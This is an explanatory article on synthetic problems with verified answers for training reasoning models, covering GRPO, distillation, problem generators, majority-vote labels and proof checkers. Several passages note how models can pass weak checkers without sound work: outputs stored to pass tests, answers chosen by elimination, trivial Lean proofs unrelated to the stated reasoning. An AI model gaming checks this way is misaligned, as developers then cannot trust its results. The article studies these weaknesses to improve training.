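# Synthetic problems with verified solutions as training data for reasoning models

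## What a verified problem is and how models learn from it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Such models learn largely by working through many problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with a computer program marking their answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to succeed with this approach, which the rest of the industry then adopted. Automatic marking works only if the correct answer is already known or a program can test whatever answer the model proposes. People have written a limited number of such problems, so developers now use ordinary programs or other language models to generate more, which are called synthetic problems with verified solutions.

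### Problems, traces and checkers

Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called the reasoning trace. It lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them one at a time, and ends with 77. The question is a verified problem because it comes with a known answer. The checker, the program that decides whether an answer is right (many papers call it a "verifier"), only has to find the final number in the model's text and compare it with 77. Developers make that number easy to find by having the model put its answer in a fixed place, such as inside a typeset box.

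A verified problem comes with either a known answer or a program that can check any proposed answer. The program is needed when a problem has many correct answers. For example, many different functions return Fibonacci numbers, so the checker runs the model's function on a few inputs whose correct outputs are known. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives symbolic equation solvers and formal theorem provers as other possible checkers, and notes that the approach doesn't work where no such program exists, as in creative writing.

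Checkers make mistakes. A compiler establishes that a program is well formed, not that it does the right thing, so the same survey seems too generous about code when it says that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". Tests can also miss errors. The three in Lambert's Fibonacci example (for the inputs 0, 1 and 10) would pass a program that merely stored those three outputs. A wrong answer that the checker accepts is a false positive. A correct answer that it rejects is a false negative, which is easy to produce by accident. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of language models, reports that models often ignored the expected answer format on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding more ways to locate the answer sometimes raised the reported scores by up to 10 points, although the models had not improved at mathematics.

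### Learning from the checker's verdict

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem without being shown how to solve it, and the verdict on its attempt becomes a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text that was rewarded.

A widely used recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. The model first attempts the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 rollouts per question in training. Suppose the model produces eight for the primes problem. Two give the correct answer, 77. Three give 78 because they count 1 as a prime, two give 75 because they leave out 2, and one gives 87 because of an addition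 error. The checker scores the two correct rollouts 1 and the other six 0.

GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse a rollout did than the others in its group. For rollout i with reward r_i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. With six right out of eight, the advantages would be +0.58 for correct rollouts and −1.73 for wrong ones. Doubling all the rewards would not change the advantages, because the factor cancels. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends slightly on how the standard deviation is computed. With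 two right out of eight, dividing by seven instead of eight inside the root gives a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. If all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem gives no training signal on that pass.

In the last step, the training algorithm updates the model. Every token of a rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives that rollout's advantage, and the algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative one less probable. Clipping and a penalty keep the change small. Clipping removes any benefit from moving a token's probability further in the favoured direction once it has changed by more than a set ratio. The penalty is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy.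 This penalty has a practical purpose, since in the experiments for *Tulu 3*, models that drifted further from their starting point typically had lower average scores across the whole set of benchmarks. After the update, the cycle starts again with new rollouts, and it eventually returns to the same questions.

Each rollout gets a single number, which applies to all its steps, sound or not. In the rollouts that answered 78, every step after the mistaken 1 was sound, including the addition, but the update makes all of them less likely. This is offset only because the same sound steps also appear in correct rollouts. Wrong steps can also be rewarded. A model that listed 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 17 and 19 would have left out two primes and included the non-prime 15, but it would still reach 77 and receive the full +1.73.

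RLVR does not depend on GRPO. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a rollout. GRPO replaces that model with the group average, which saves memory and computation.

The same eight rollouts also serve to measure ability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, here 0.25. For larger k it is tempting to compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)^k, which gives 0.68 for k = 4. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut comes out consistently too low, and used the following estimate instead, for n sampled attempts of which c are correct:

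pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Eight rollouts yield 70 sets of four, of which 15 contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The gap between pass@1 and pass@4 shows how much room RLVR has to improve the model, since it can reward only what the model already produces now and then. Lambert describes the training as turning behaviour that worked only occasionally in the original model into robust behaviour. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

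### Learning from a teacher's working

In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes several traces for the primes question. The developer may keep them all or use the checker to discard those that do not end in 77, a step known as rejection sampling. A weaker model, the student, then learns to reproduce the remaining traces one token at a time.

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) define the training target as a trace followed by a final answer. The loss is the sum of −log p over all the target's tokens, where p is the probability the student gave each token. Suppose the teacher's text runs "the primes below 20 are 2". If the student gave the "2" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; if the probability was 0.01, it adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most at the tokens to which it had given the lowest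 probability. It also gets a correction at every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for the whole rollout.

The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that these probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher wrote, because they also show how likely each alternative was. Imitating the text alone works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable.

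Either way, the student practises continuing the teacher's text and never its own. A teacher that never lists 1 as a prime gives the student no example of noticing that mistake and recovering from it. The student's errors can then compound. Song and Zheng cite a result from the older literature on imitation learning that if the learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's own path, its accumulated loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by order εT² in the worst case. Doubling the length of a trace could thus quadruple the gap, which is a concern for models whose traces run to thousands of tokens. The typical gap may be much smaller.

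On-policy distillation was designed for this difficulty. The student writes the rollout, as in RLVR, and the teacher then scores each token of it. In the variant that *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examines, the score of token y_t, given the question and everything written before it, is

A_t = log(teacher's probability of y_t) − log(student's probability of y_t)

Suppose the student starts its list with 1. It gave that token a probability of 0.40, and the teacher, given the same text, assigns it 0.02. The score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. In another rollout the student starts with 2, to which it gave 0.50 and the teacher gives 0.95, for a score of +0.64. These scores replace the GRPO advantage in the update. The negative of their average over text the student generates is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero when the two assign the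 same probabilities.

The final "78" of the first rollout would receive almost no penalty, because it is the correct sum for a list that begins with 1 and the teacher assigns it the same probability as the student does. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company that helped to popularise the method, shows this on a real rollout. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's penalties were far more precise than a checker's single zero. They fell most heavily on the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, and the wrong final answer received none.

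On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines quote figures from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, where ordinary distillation brought a student model to 55.0% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning from there reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, which requires a stronger teacher model that has to be trained first.

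The scores also have weaknesses. A negative score marks a token as poor without identifying a better one. According to Song and Zheng, the resulting update favours the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have, so a good continuation that the student is very unlikely to generate gets little help. They add that even a capable teacher's scores can be misleading once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher is then judging text unlike anything it would have written. The student can also agree with the teacher and still be wrong. If the teacher treated 1 as prime, the student would learn to do the same, with no checker to catch the error.

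### What each method needs from the data

| Method | Who writes the attempt | What the learner gets back | What the problem must come with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | The model in training | One verdict per rollout | A checker, but no worked solution |
| Distillation | The teacher | A target at every token | A worked solution; a checker is optional |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A score at every token | Neither, but the teacher must be on hand during training |

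Which problems are worth making depends considerably on the training method. RLVR can use a puzzle that nobody can explain how to solve, as long as a program can check the answer and the model in training sometimes finds it. Ordinary distillation can't use that puzzle until a teacher has written out a solution, but it can use a question with no known answer if the teacher's working is worth imitating. On-policy distillation in its basic form requires the least from the problem but the most from the teacher, because the developer must be able to read the teacher's probabilities, not just its text.

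### From STaR to RLVR

The practice of training a model on its own correct solutions is older than the terms now used for it. In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a few worked examples. The model wrote a rationale, their word for a reasoning trace, and an answer for each question in a dataset. They kept only the rationales that reached the right answer, trained the original model on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and trained it on the rationale with the hint removed.

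"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" used synthetic verified problems from the outset, since one of its three test domains was addition, with 50,000 randomly generated problems. After 16 rounds of training, the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without rationales. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%, nearly level with a fine-tuned model some 30 times larger. On grade-school word problems it reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

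Zelikman and colleagues met two difficulties that persist in the field. Without the hints, the model stopped improving once it stopped solving new problems, because it learned nothing from failed attempts. It could also reach right answers through bad reasoning, since a random guess on a question with five options is right one time in five. When they sampled with more randomness to collect more successes, a larger share of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse.

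*Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November 2024 and presented the method as a simplified form of earlier work such as STaR. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fitted better because code and precise instructions often have a test to pass but no single true answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The average over all benchmarks rose slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8, so the narrow training had not weakened the model's general abilities, as it had in some earlier attempts.

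### Why developers began to generate problems

The same project had a small stock of suitable problems. Its whole RLVR mixture held about 30,000 prompts. GSM8K's training set has 7,473 problems, and the team used each one about 13 times in its trial runs. Lambert reports that RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over a few data points, while ordinary fine-tuning makes one or two.

Zelikman and colleagues say that hand-written rationales are expensive and that collecting them for every interesting problem is infeasible. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need rationales, but it still needs a dependable answer or test for each problem. Even published problems may lack one. The DeepSeek-R1 team had to write tests for several thousand programming contest problems because the contest sites keep theirs private.

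Problems also become less useful for training as a model learns to solve them. The 70-billion-parameter version of *Tulu 3* scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR, which the team attributes to the model having little left to learn there. That is plausible, but the run used a low learning rate and barely changed the model, so weak training may also explain part of the result.

Published problems can also leak. Once a test is on the web, it can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memorization. *Tulu 3* screened its training data for test questions, but acknowledged that closed models might have trained on the tests it used to compare them.

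For the primes question, a few lines of code called a procedural generator remove most of these limits. The code picks a number N, lists the primes below it, adds them up, and prints a question with its answer. Each new N gives another problem, a larger N gives a harder one, and the answer takes almost no effort to produce. A developer can also hold back some values of N for a test that is unlikely to appear on any web page. But the generator doesn't add variety, because even ten thousand values of N give only one kind of question. Lambert describes the core of progress on RLVR as having "a variety and depth of these verifiable problems".

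## How problems with known answers are made

There are six common ways to make a verified problem. A generator can compute the answer itself, as it does for the primes question. A developer can also start from an answer and build a question around it, chain existing problems together, or hide part of a text and ask the model to restore it. A language model can write the question and choose the answer by a vote among several attempts. The problem can also ask for a program or a proof, which a machine then tests. These methods differ most in how far a developer can trust the answer, and each has its own typical errors.

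### Generating a problem and solving it by program

In one of the simplest cases, a generator draws random numbers, sorts a copy of the list with a standard routine and stores the result as the answer. Arithmetic problems are made the same way. For example, a few lines of code can factor 656 into primes and store 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 41. The model must reach the same answer by reasoning in text, without running code, because the purpose is to train its reasoning rather than to obtain the answer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compare this to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though a calculator would be faster and more reliable.

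Logic puzzles need one more precaution. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, some inhabitants of an island always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, print an example that calls the two groups sages and fools. Zoey says that Riley is a fool. Riley says that Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage. A program can simply try all four possibilities:

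| Zoey | Riley | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Sage | No: Zoey, a truth-teller, has called Riley a fool |
| Sage | Fool | No: Riley, a liar, has said something true |
| Fool | Sage | Yes |
| Fool | Fool | No: Zoey, a liar, has said something true |

Only one line remains, so the puzzle has a single answer. If each had called the other a sage, "both sages" and "both fools" would both fit, and a checker that stored only one of these answers would reject the other. A generator that produces random statements therefore has to count each puzzle's solutions and discard every puzzle that doesn't have exactly one. Counting takes much more computation as inhabitants are added, because each one doubles the number of cases, and twenty give more than a million.

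*Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 such generators, is a good example of how people design them. The largest groups cover algorithms (32 generators), games (18) and pattern recognition (14), while geometry has four and code has two. Stojanovski and colleagues required that a program be able to verify every answer, that there be too many possible answers for guessing and tricks to gain much, and that adjustable settings control the difficulty. Some settings make a problem harder, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others change its structure, such as the depth of a proof, or only its style. In the island puzzle, adjusting the number of inhabitants changes the difficulty, while replacing the words "sage" and "fool" changes only the style.

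For sorting, the easy setting uses 3 to 10 numbers between −100 and 100, with at most two decimal places. The hard setting uses 50 to 100 numbers between −500 and 500, with two to four decimal places. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, fell by 26% on algorithm problems and by 72% on code problems, though the code figure comes from only two generators.

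Other suites control difficulty differently. *Reasoning Core* (2026) gives each generator a single continuous difficulty setting and rounds at random where a parameter must be a whole number, so a value of 3.4 would mean three variables in most problems and four in the rest. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) has separate settings for the length of the proof and the number of plausible conclusions to choose from in its logic problems. Zeng and colleagues require that every easier problem be contained in a harder one. For example, a model that can sort N + 1 numbers can also sort N, since it could add one very small number to the front of the list. This guarantees that the levels are in the right order, but not that a higher level requires a new idea, since sorting 100 numbers may only take more steps than sorting ten.

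The answer is as reliable as the program that computes it, which is very reliable for sorting or arithmetic. The wording of the problem is less reliable. A shortest-path problem in *Reasoning Gym* contains an instruction to output a sequence of directions but ends with a request for "the length of the shortest path". The stored answer is "up right right", so the reply "3" would not match even though it correctly answers the last sentence. Because the fault is in the template, it recurs in every problem the generator produces, but a single correction fixes them all.

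Procedural generators are limited mainly in the range of subjects they can cover. Stojanovski and colleagues concede that they are poorly suited to tasks that call for extensive knowledge or creativity. They can also produce visual problems; *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators that each produce an image and a question about it. Each new type of problem takes programming time, which *ReSyn* (2026) reduces by having a language model write the generator and checker. After that, new instances cost almost nothing. By comparison, Zeng and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours for DeepMath-103K, a fixed collection of mathematics problems.

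### Working backwards from the answer

Some problems are hard to solve even for a program, but easy to construct if the developer has the answer first. Take the function x² sin x. Its derivative follows mechanically from the product rule:

2x sin x + x² cos x

The problem is then to find an antiderivative of this expression, meaning a function whose derivative is that expression. The generator does not need to integrate to produce the answer.

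The checker also avoids integration by differentiating the model's answer and testing whether the result equals the given expression, for instance by computing both at several values of x. If the model answers x² sin x + 2x cos x, the derivative is x² cos x + 2 cos x. This equals 2 at x = 0, where the given expression equals 0, so the answer is wrong. If the model answers x² sin x + 5, the derivative matches and the answer is right, although it differs from the function the generator started with. A checker that compared only the text of the two formulas would have wrongly rejected this answer.

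A Sudoku generator works the same way. It fills a grid according to the rules and then blanks out cells. One of the small puzzles in *Reasoning Gym* uses a 4×4 grid, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4, and leaves only four cells filled:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | _ | _ | _ |
| _ | 3 | _ | _ |
| _ | 1 | 3 | _ |
| _ | _ | _ | _ |

These four clues determine the whole grid. The second column still needs a 2 and a 4, and the top row already has a 4, so the 2 goes at the top, and the other cells follow one after another. If the generator had blanked out the 4 as well, the remaining clues would contain neither a 2 nor a 4, so swapping all the 2s and 4s in the solution would give a second valid grid. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by having the checker test the rules of Sudoku instead of comparing the model's grid with a stored one. Such a checker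 must also confirm that the clues are still in place, or any valid grid the model had memorised would pass.

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) formally defines the kind of procedure both checkers use. Verify(x, y) always finishes, and it returns 1 exactly when y is a valid solution to problem x. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to compute y from x.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. Suppose a map has 20 towns joined by one-way roads, and the task is to find a route that visits each town exactly once. A generator can pick a random order of the towns, add a road from each town to the next, and then add other roads as decoys. A program can check a proposed route by confirming that it lists all 20 towns and that the 19 roads it uses exist. But a program searching for a route faces about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Good algorithms rule out most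 of them early, but the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case for this and other NP-complete problems. Zeng and colleagues see long-term promise in such problems because developers could train models on ones too complex for people to solve, and therefore to write example solutions for.

A typical generated problem can be much easier than the worst case. An ordinary program solves a newspaper Sudoku almost instantly, and a map with few decoy roads is easy too. Checking is quick only for answers whose correctness can be seen by inspection. A program can quickly confirm that a route is valid, but to confirm that it is the shortest, or that no route exists, it generally has to do as much work as solving the problem.

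Working backwards also skews the selection of problems. It produces only integrals that can be written in terms of elementary functions, which excludes the integral of e^(−x²), for example. The expression 2x sin x + x² cos x also looks very much like the output of the product rule, and a model could learn to recognize that pattern without learning much about integration in general.

### Chaining problems together

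Developers can make a new problem from ones with known answers by using the answer to one as an input to the next. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this with grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In its example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, and her parents and grandparents give her $15 and $30, so she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter James writes to two friends twice a week. He therefore writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages a year, and only this final answer is checked.

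Changing a number in a word problem normally changes its answer, so someone has to recompute it. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, found a way around this. One of their problems asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. Another asks the solver to simplify

2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9)

In one example, two problems are linked by naming the first answer X, replacing the 1 in the second problem's "5p + 1" with Y, and adding the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." A solver who finds X = 7 gets Y = 1, which restores the original second problem, so its stored answer, 16p − 31, is still correct.

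The length of the chain controls the difficulty. Before training, the model that Motwani and colleagues used, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828² = 68.6% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to separate skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

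Errors in the source problems carry over into the chains built from them. If 2% of the source problems had wrong answers, almost 10% of five-problem chains would contain at least one. The links can also be wrong, especially when a language model writes them. Xu and colleagues began with 240,000 candidate pairs and kept about 199,000 after a series of checks, but the model that wrote the links also did most of the checking. They quote an error rate below 2% from earlier work with the same procedure and acknowledge that they did no systematic human audit. A solver might also reach the final answer without solving the first problem, say by guessing that Y is 1. This seems rare, since only 0.43% of the attempts they analysed had a correct final answer but a wrong X.

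Chaining is more dependable when the parts are programs, because a computer can run the whole chain. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) join generators whenever the output of one has the same type as the input of the next. They then discard combinations that crash, take too long or collapse to trivial outputs such as 0 or 1.

### Turning existing text into multiple-choice questions

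Textbooks and forums contain much reasoning that no program can check, such as proofs and explanations in chemistry or medicine. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns such text into verified problems by hiding a step. GPT-5 selects a few consecutive sentences or lines that matter to a passage's argument, replaces them with a blank, and writes wrong alternatives in a similar style. The model in training sees the passage and the shuffled options, and the checker only compares the letter the model picks with the correct one.

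One of their passages explains why a dark blue solution forms when someone adds ammonia to copper sulfate. The hidden step is the reaction of ammonia with water:

NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻

The wrong options include NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻ and NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻. A student who knows no copper chemistry could reject both because the atoms don't balance. The text just before the blank also states that ammonia generates OH⁻ in solution, and of the four options printed in the paper, only the correct one has OH⁻ on the right-hand side.

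Lu and colleagues noticed this habit of solving by elimination. With three options, most of their mathematics questions were too easy for the model they tested. With nine options, the model had a mix of right and wrong answers across 16 attempts on over 70% of the questions, which is what RLVR needs. That figure somewhat overstates the method's success, since a model picking among nine options at random would also get mixed results on about 85% of questions. Asking the model to write the missing step would rule out lucky guesses, but when they tried this, the model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the questions. It tended to ignore the blank and solve the whole problem from the start.

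The "known answer" is whatever the source contained, and nobody has verified it. Lu and colleagues say the solutions in their forum data are occasionally incomplete. Another language model wrote the solutions to their programming questions, and no test confirmed them. An option marked wrong can also be right. In one of their examples, a C program needs memory for five integers. The option marked correct reserves exactly that, while one marked wrong reserves space for five memory addresses. On ordinary computers an address takes up at least as much room as an integer, so that program would run too.

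In return, the method can be used for almost any subject. Lu and colleagues made over 700,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science, and tried them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR. The model was solving only about a quarter of its old training problems on some attempts and failing them on others, and its results on the rest no longer varied.

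| Further training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Old problems only | With the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.63 points | +2.71 points |
| Programming | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| Science | +0.13 | +3.48 |

The gains in mathematics and programming are more persuasive because those tests mostly aren't multiple-choice. The science test, GPQA Diamond, is multiple-choice, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain there, which was the largest. It may also explain part of the gain in a second trial, in which training on 180,000 questions made from web pages about cybersecurity raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of that gain came from a single multiple-choice test.

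### Taking the answer from a vote

A language model can also write entirely new questions, but these don't come with reliable answers. A common workaround is to have a model attempt each question several times and treat the most frequent answer as correct.

Among the eight rollouts for the primes question, for example, the wrong answer 78 was more common than the correct 77 and would win the vote. GRPO would then assign an advantage of +1.29 to the three rollouts that counted 1 as a prime and −0.77 to all the others, including the two correct ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the update makes the popular wrong answer more likely, which gives it a larger share of the vote in the next round.

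Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two errors. The winner of a particular vote may, by chance, differ from the answer the model gives most often in the long run. And the answer the model gives most often may be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability ρ, the probability of the chance error in a vote of m attempts is at most

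exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With 255 attempts, the formula gives 0.6% for both ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, but the vote is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second. Both cases produce a split of about 60 to 40, so the split can't be used to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the sources were independent. *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic:

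odds after agreement = odds before × the product, over all sources, of P(support if right) / P(support if wrong)

Suppose an answer starts at even odds, and each source is three times as likely to support a right answer as a wrong one. Five independent sources that support it raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If the five always err together, they count as one source, and the odds rise only to 3 to 1. The paper presents the formula only as intuition, because its own sources share a training process. Repeated attempts by one model are even less independent, since they differ only in the random sampling.

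Using different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the effect, because errors concentrate on a few tempting options, whereas wrong answers to an open numerical question can vary more.

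On easy material, votes can be quite accurate. For *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert reviewed 400 product-data labels on which a generating model and a panel of other models agreed, and overturned only 12 (3%). But reading an attribute off a product description takes little reasoning, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. This is a problem because training benefits most from questions the model can't yet answer reliably. R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions for another, favours questions on which the solver matches its own majority answer only about half the time. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) notes that such majority-vote labels become less reliable as the questions get harder.

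One remedy, in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to reward an answer only when the votes concentrate on it and it has a clear lead over the alternatives. This discards scattered votes, such as those on the primes question, but it can't catch an error that the model makes consistently, because a vote depends only on what models tend to answer. By contrast, the result of a sorting program depends on the numbers in the list, and the conclusion of a valid proof follows from its premises whoever wrote it.

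### Tests for programs and proofs for theorems

The task can also ask for something that a machine can run or check line by line, instead of a short answer. For example, the primes question could become "write a function that returns the sum of all primes below N". The developer supplies inputs with their correct outputs, such as 17 for N = 10 and 77 for N = 20. These tests catch a function that counts 1 as a prime, but miss one that includes N itself, because neither 10 nor 20 is prime. Adding a test for N = 2, where the correct output is 0, catches that mistake.

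Good tests are hard to produce in bulk. Lu and colleagues report that of the 1,656,000 new questions generated for rStar-Coder, a large set of programming problems, only 380,000 (23%) got tests. A new question has no official solution to supply the correct outputs, so the procedure compares the outputs of several candidate solutions. This has some of the weakness of a vote, because the candidates can agree on a wrong output.

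Proofs offer the strongest guarantee of all. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. A developer could pose the following statement, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

`theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`

The model has to supply the proof. It might write a as r + r and b as s + s, and then rearrange the sum into (r + s) + (r + s). If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is true, no matter how the model found it.

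The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b + b always equals a. This is false for natural numbers in Lean, because subtraction stops at zero: 3 − 5 gives 0, and adding 5 gives 5. A careless translation can thus turn a true claim into an unprovable one. The opposite error, making a false claim provable, is worse for training. *VeriLogic* (2026) translates logic problems from ordinary language into Lean premises and a target statement. If such a translation introduced two contradictory premises, Lean would accept a proof of any target.

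A valid proof also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying it is sound. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested a model that reasoned in words and then wrote a complete Lean proof. Lean accepted the proof in only 13.8% of attempts on one set of logic problems and 4.4% on a harder set. The accepted proofs were typically a single command that made Lean find the simplification automatically, and had little to do with the reasoning in words. Training with this proof check lowered both the accuracy of the answers and the soundness of the reasoning, compared with rewarding only the final answer.

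### How the six constructions compare

The most reliable ways to construct problems cover the fewest subjects. A developer who wants to train a model on medicine or law has to rely mainly on existing text or on votes, where errors are more likely and harder to find.

| Construction | Reliability of the answer | Range of subjects | Control of difficulty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve by program | High, but a bug or unclear wording affects every instance | Arithmetic, logic, puzzles, graphs and whatever else a program can solve | Direct, through settings | Programming time for each type of problem, then almost nothing |
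| Work backwards | Very high if the checker tests the conditions of the problem | Problems whose solutions are easy to check | Through settings, though a large instance can still be easy | Low, with no need for a solver |
| Chain problems | Depends on the parts and links, and errors accumulate | The subjects of the original problems, if one answer can feed the next | Through the number of links | Low for programs; several model calls per problem for worded questions |
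| Hide a step in a text | Depends on the source and on the wrong options | Almost any subject with written explanations | Rough, through the number of options and by filtering | A call to a strong model for each question |
| Take a vote | Good on easy questions, poor on hard ones | Any subject with short answers that a program can compare | Indirect, through how often attempts agree | Several attempts at every question |
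| Test a program or check a proof | Tests miss some errors; a proof is all but certain, its translation less so | Programming and formal mathematics | Limited, through the choice of task | High for writing tests or translating statements, low for running the checks |

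## When a checked answer gives a learning signal, in theory

A correct answer key doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from a problem. Under GRPO, the signal comes from differences in reward between rollouts, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. If the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training makes the model worse.

### Why difficulty matters

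Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every advantage is zero, so the chance of getting no signal is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight rollouts, this gives:

| Success rate p | Groups with no signal | Rollouts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
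| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.25 (the primes problem) | 10% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 99% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups don't reduce the compute needed to get a signal from a hard problem. If a problem has a 1% success rate, going from 8 rollouts to 16 lowers the chance of getting no signal from 92% to 85%, but each group takes twice as much compute.

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) prove in *ThinkPrior* that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the squared advantages add up to the same total whatever the mix. In the primes example, two right and six wrong rollouts give 2 × 3 + 6 × ⅓ = 8, and four of each would give 8 × 1 = 8. By this measure, difficulty affects only how often a problem gives a signal. The average update is still largest at medium difficulty. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), its size varies with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the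 success rate. This is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 1%.

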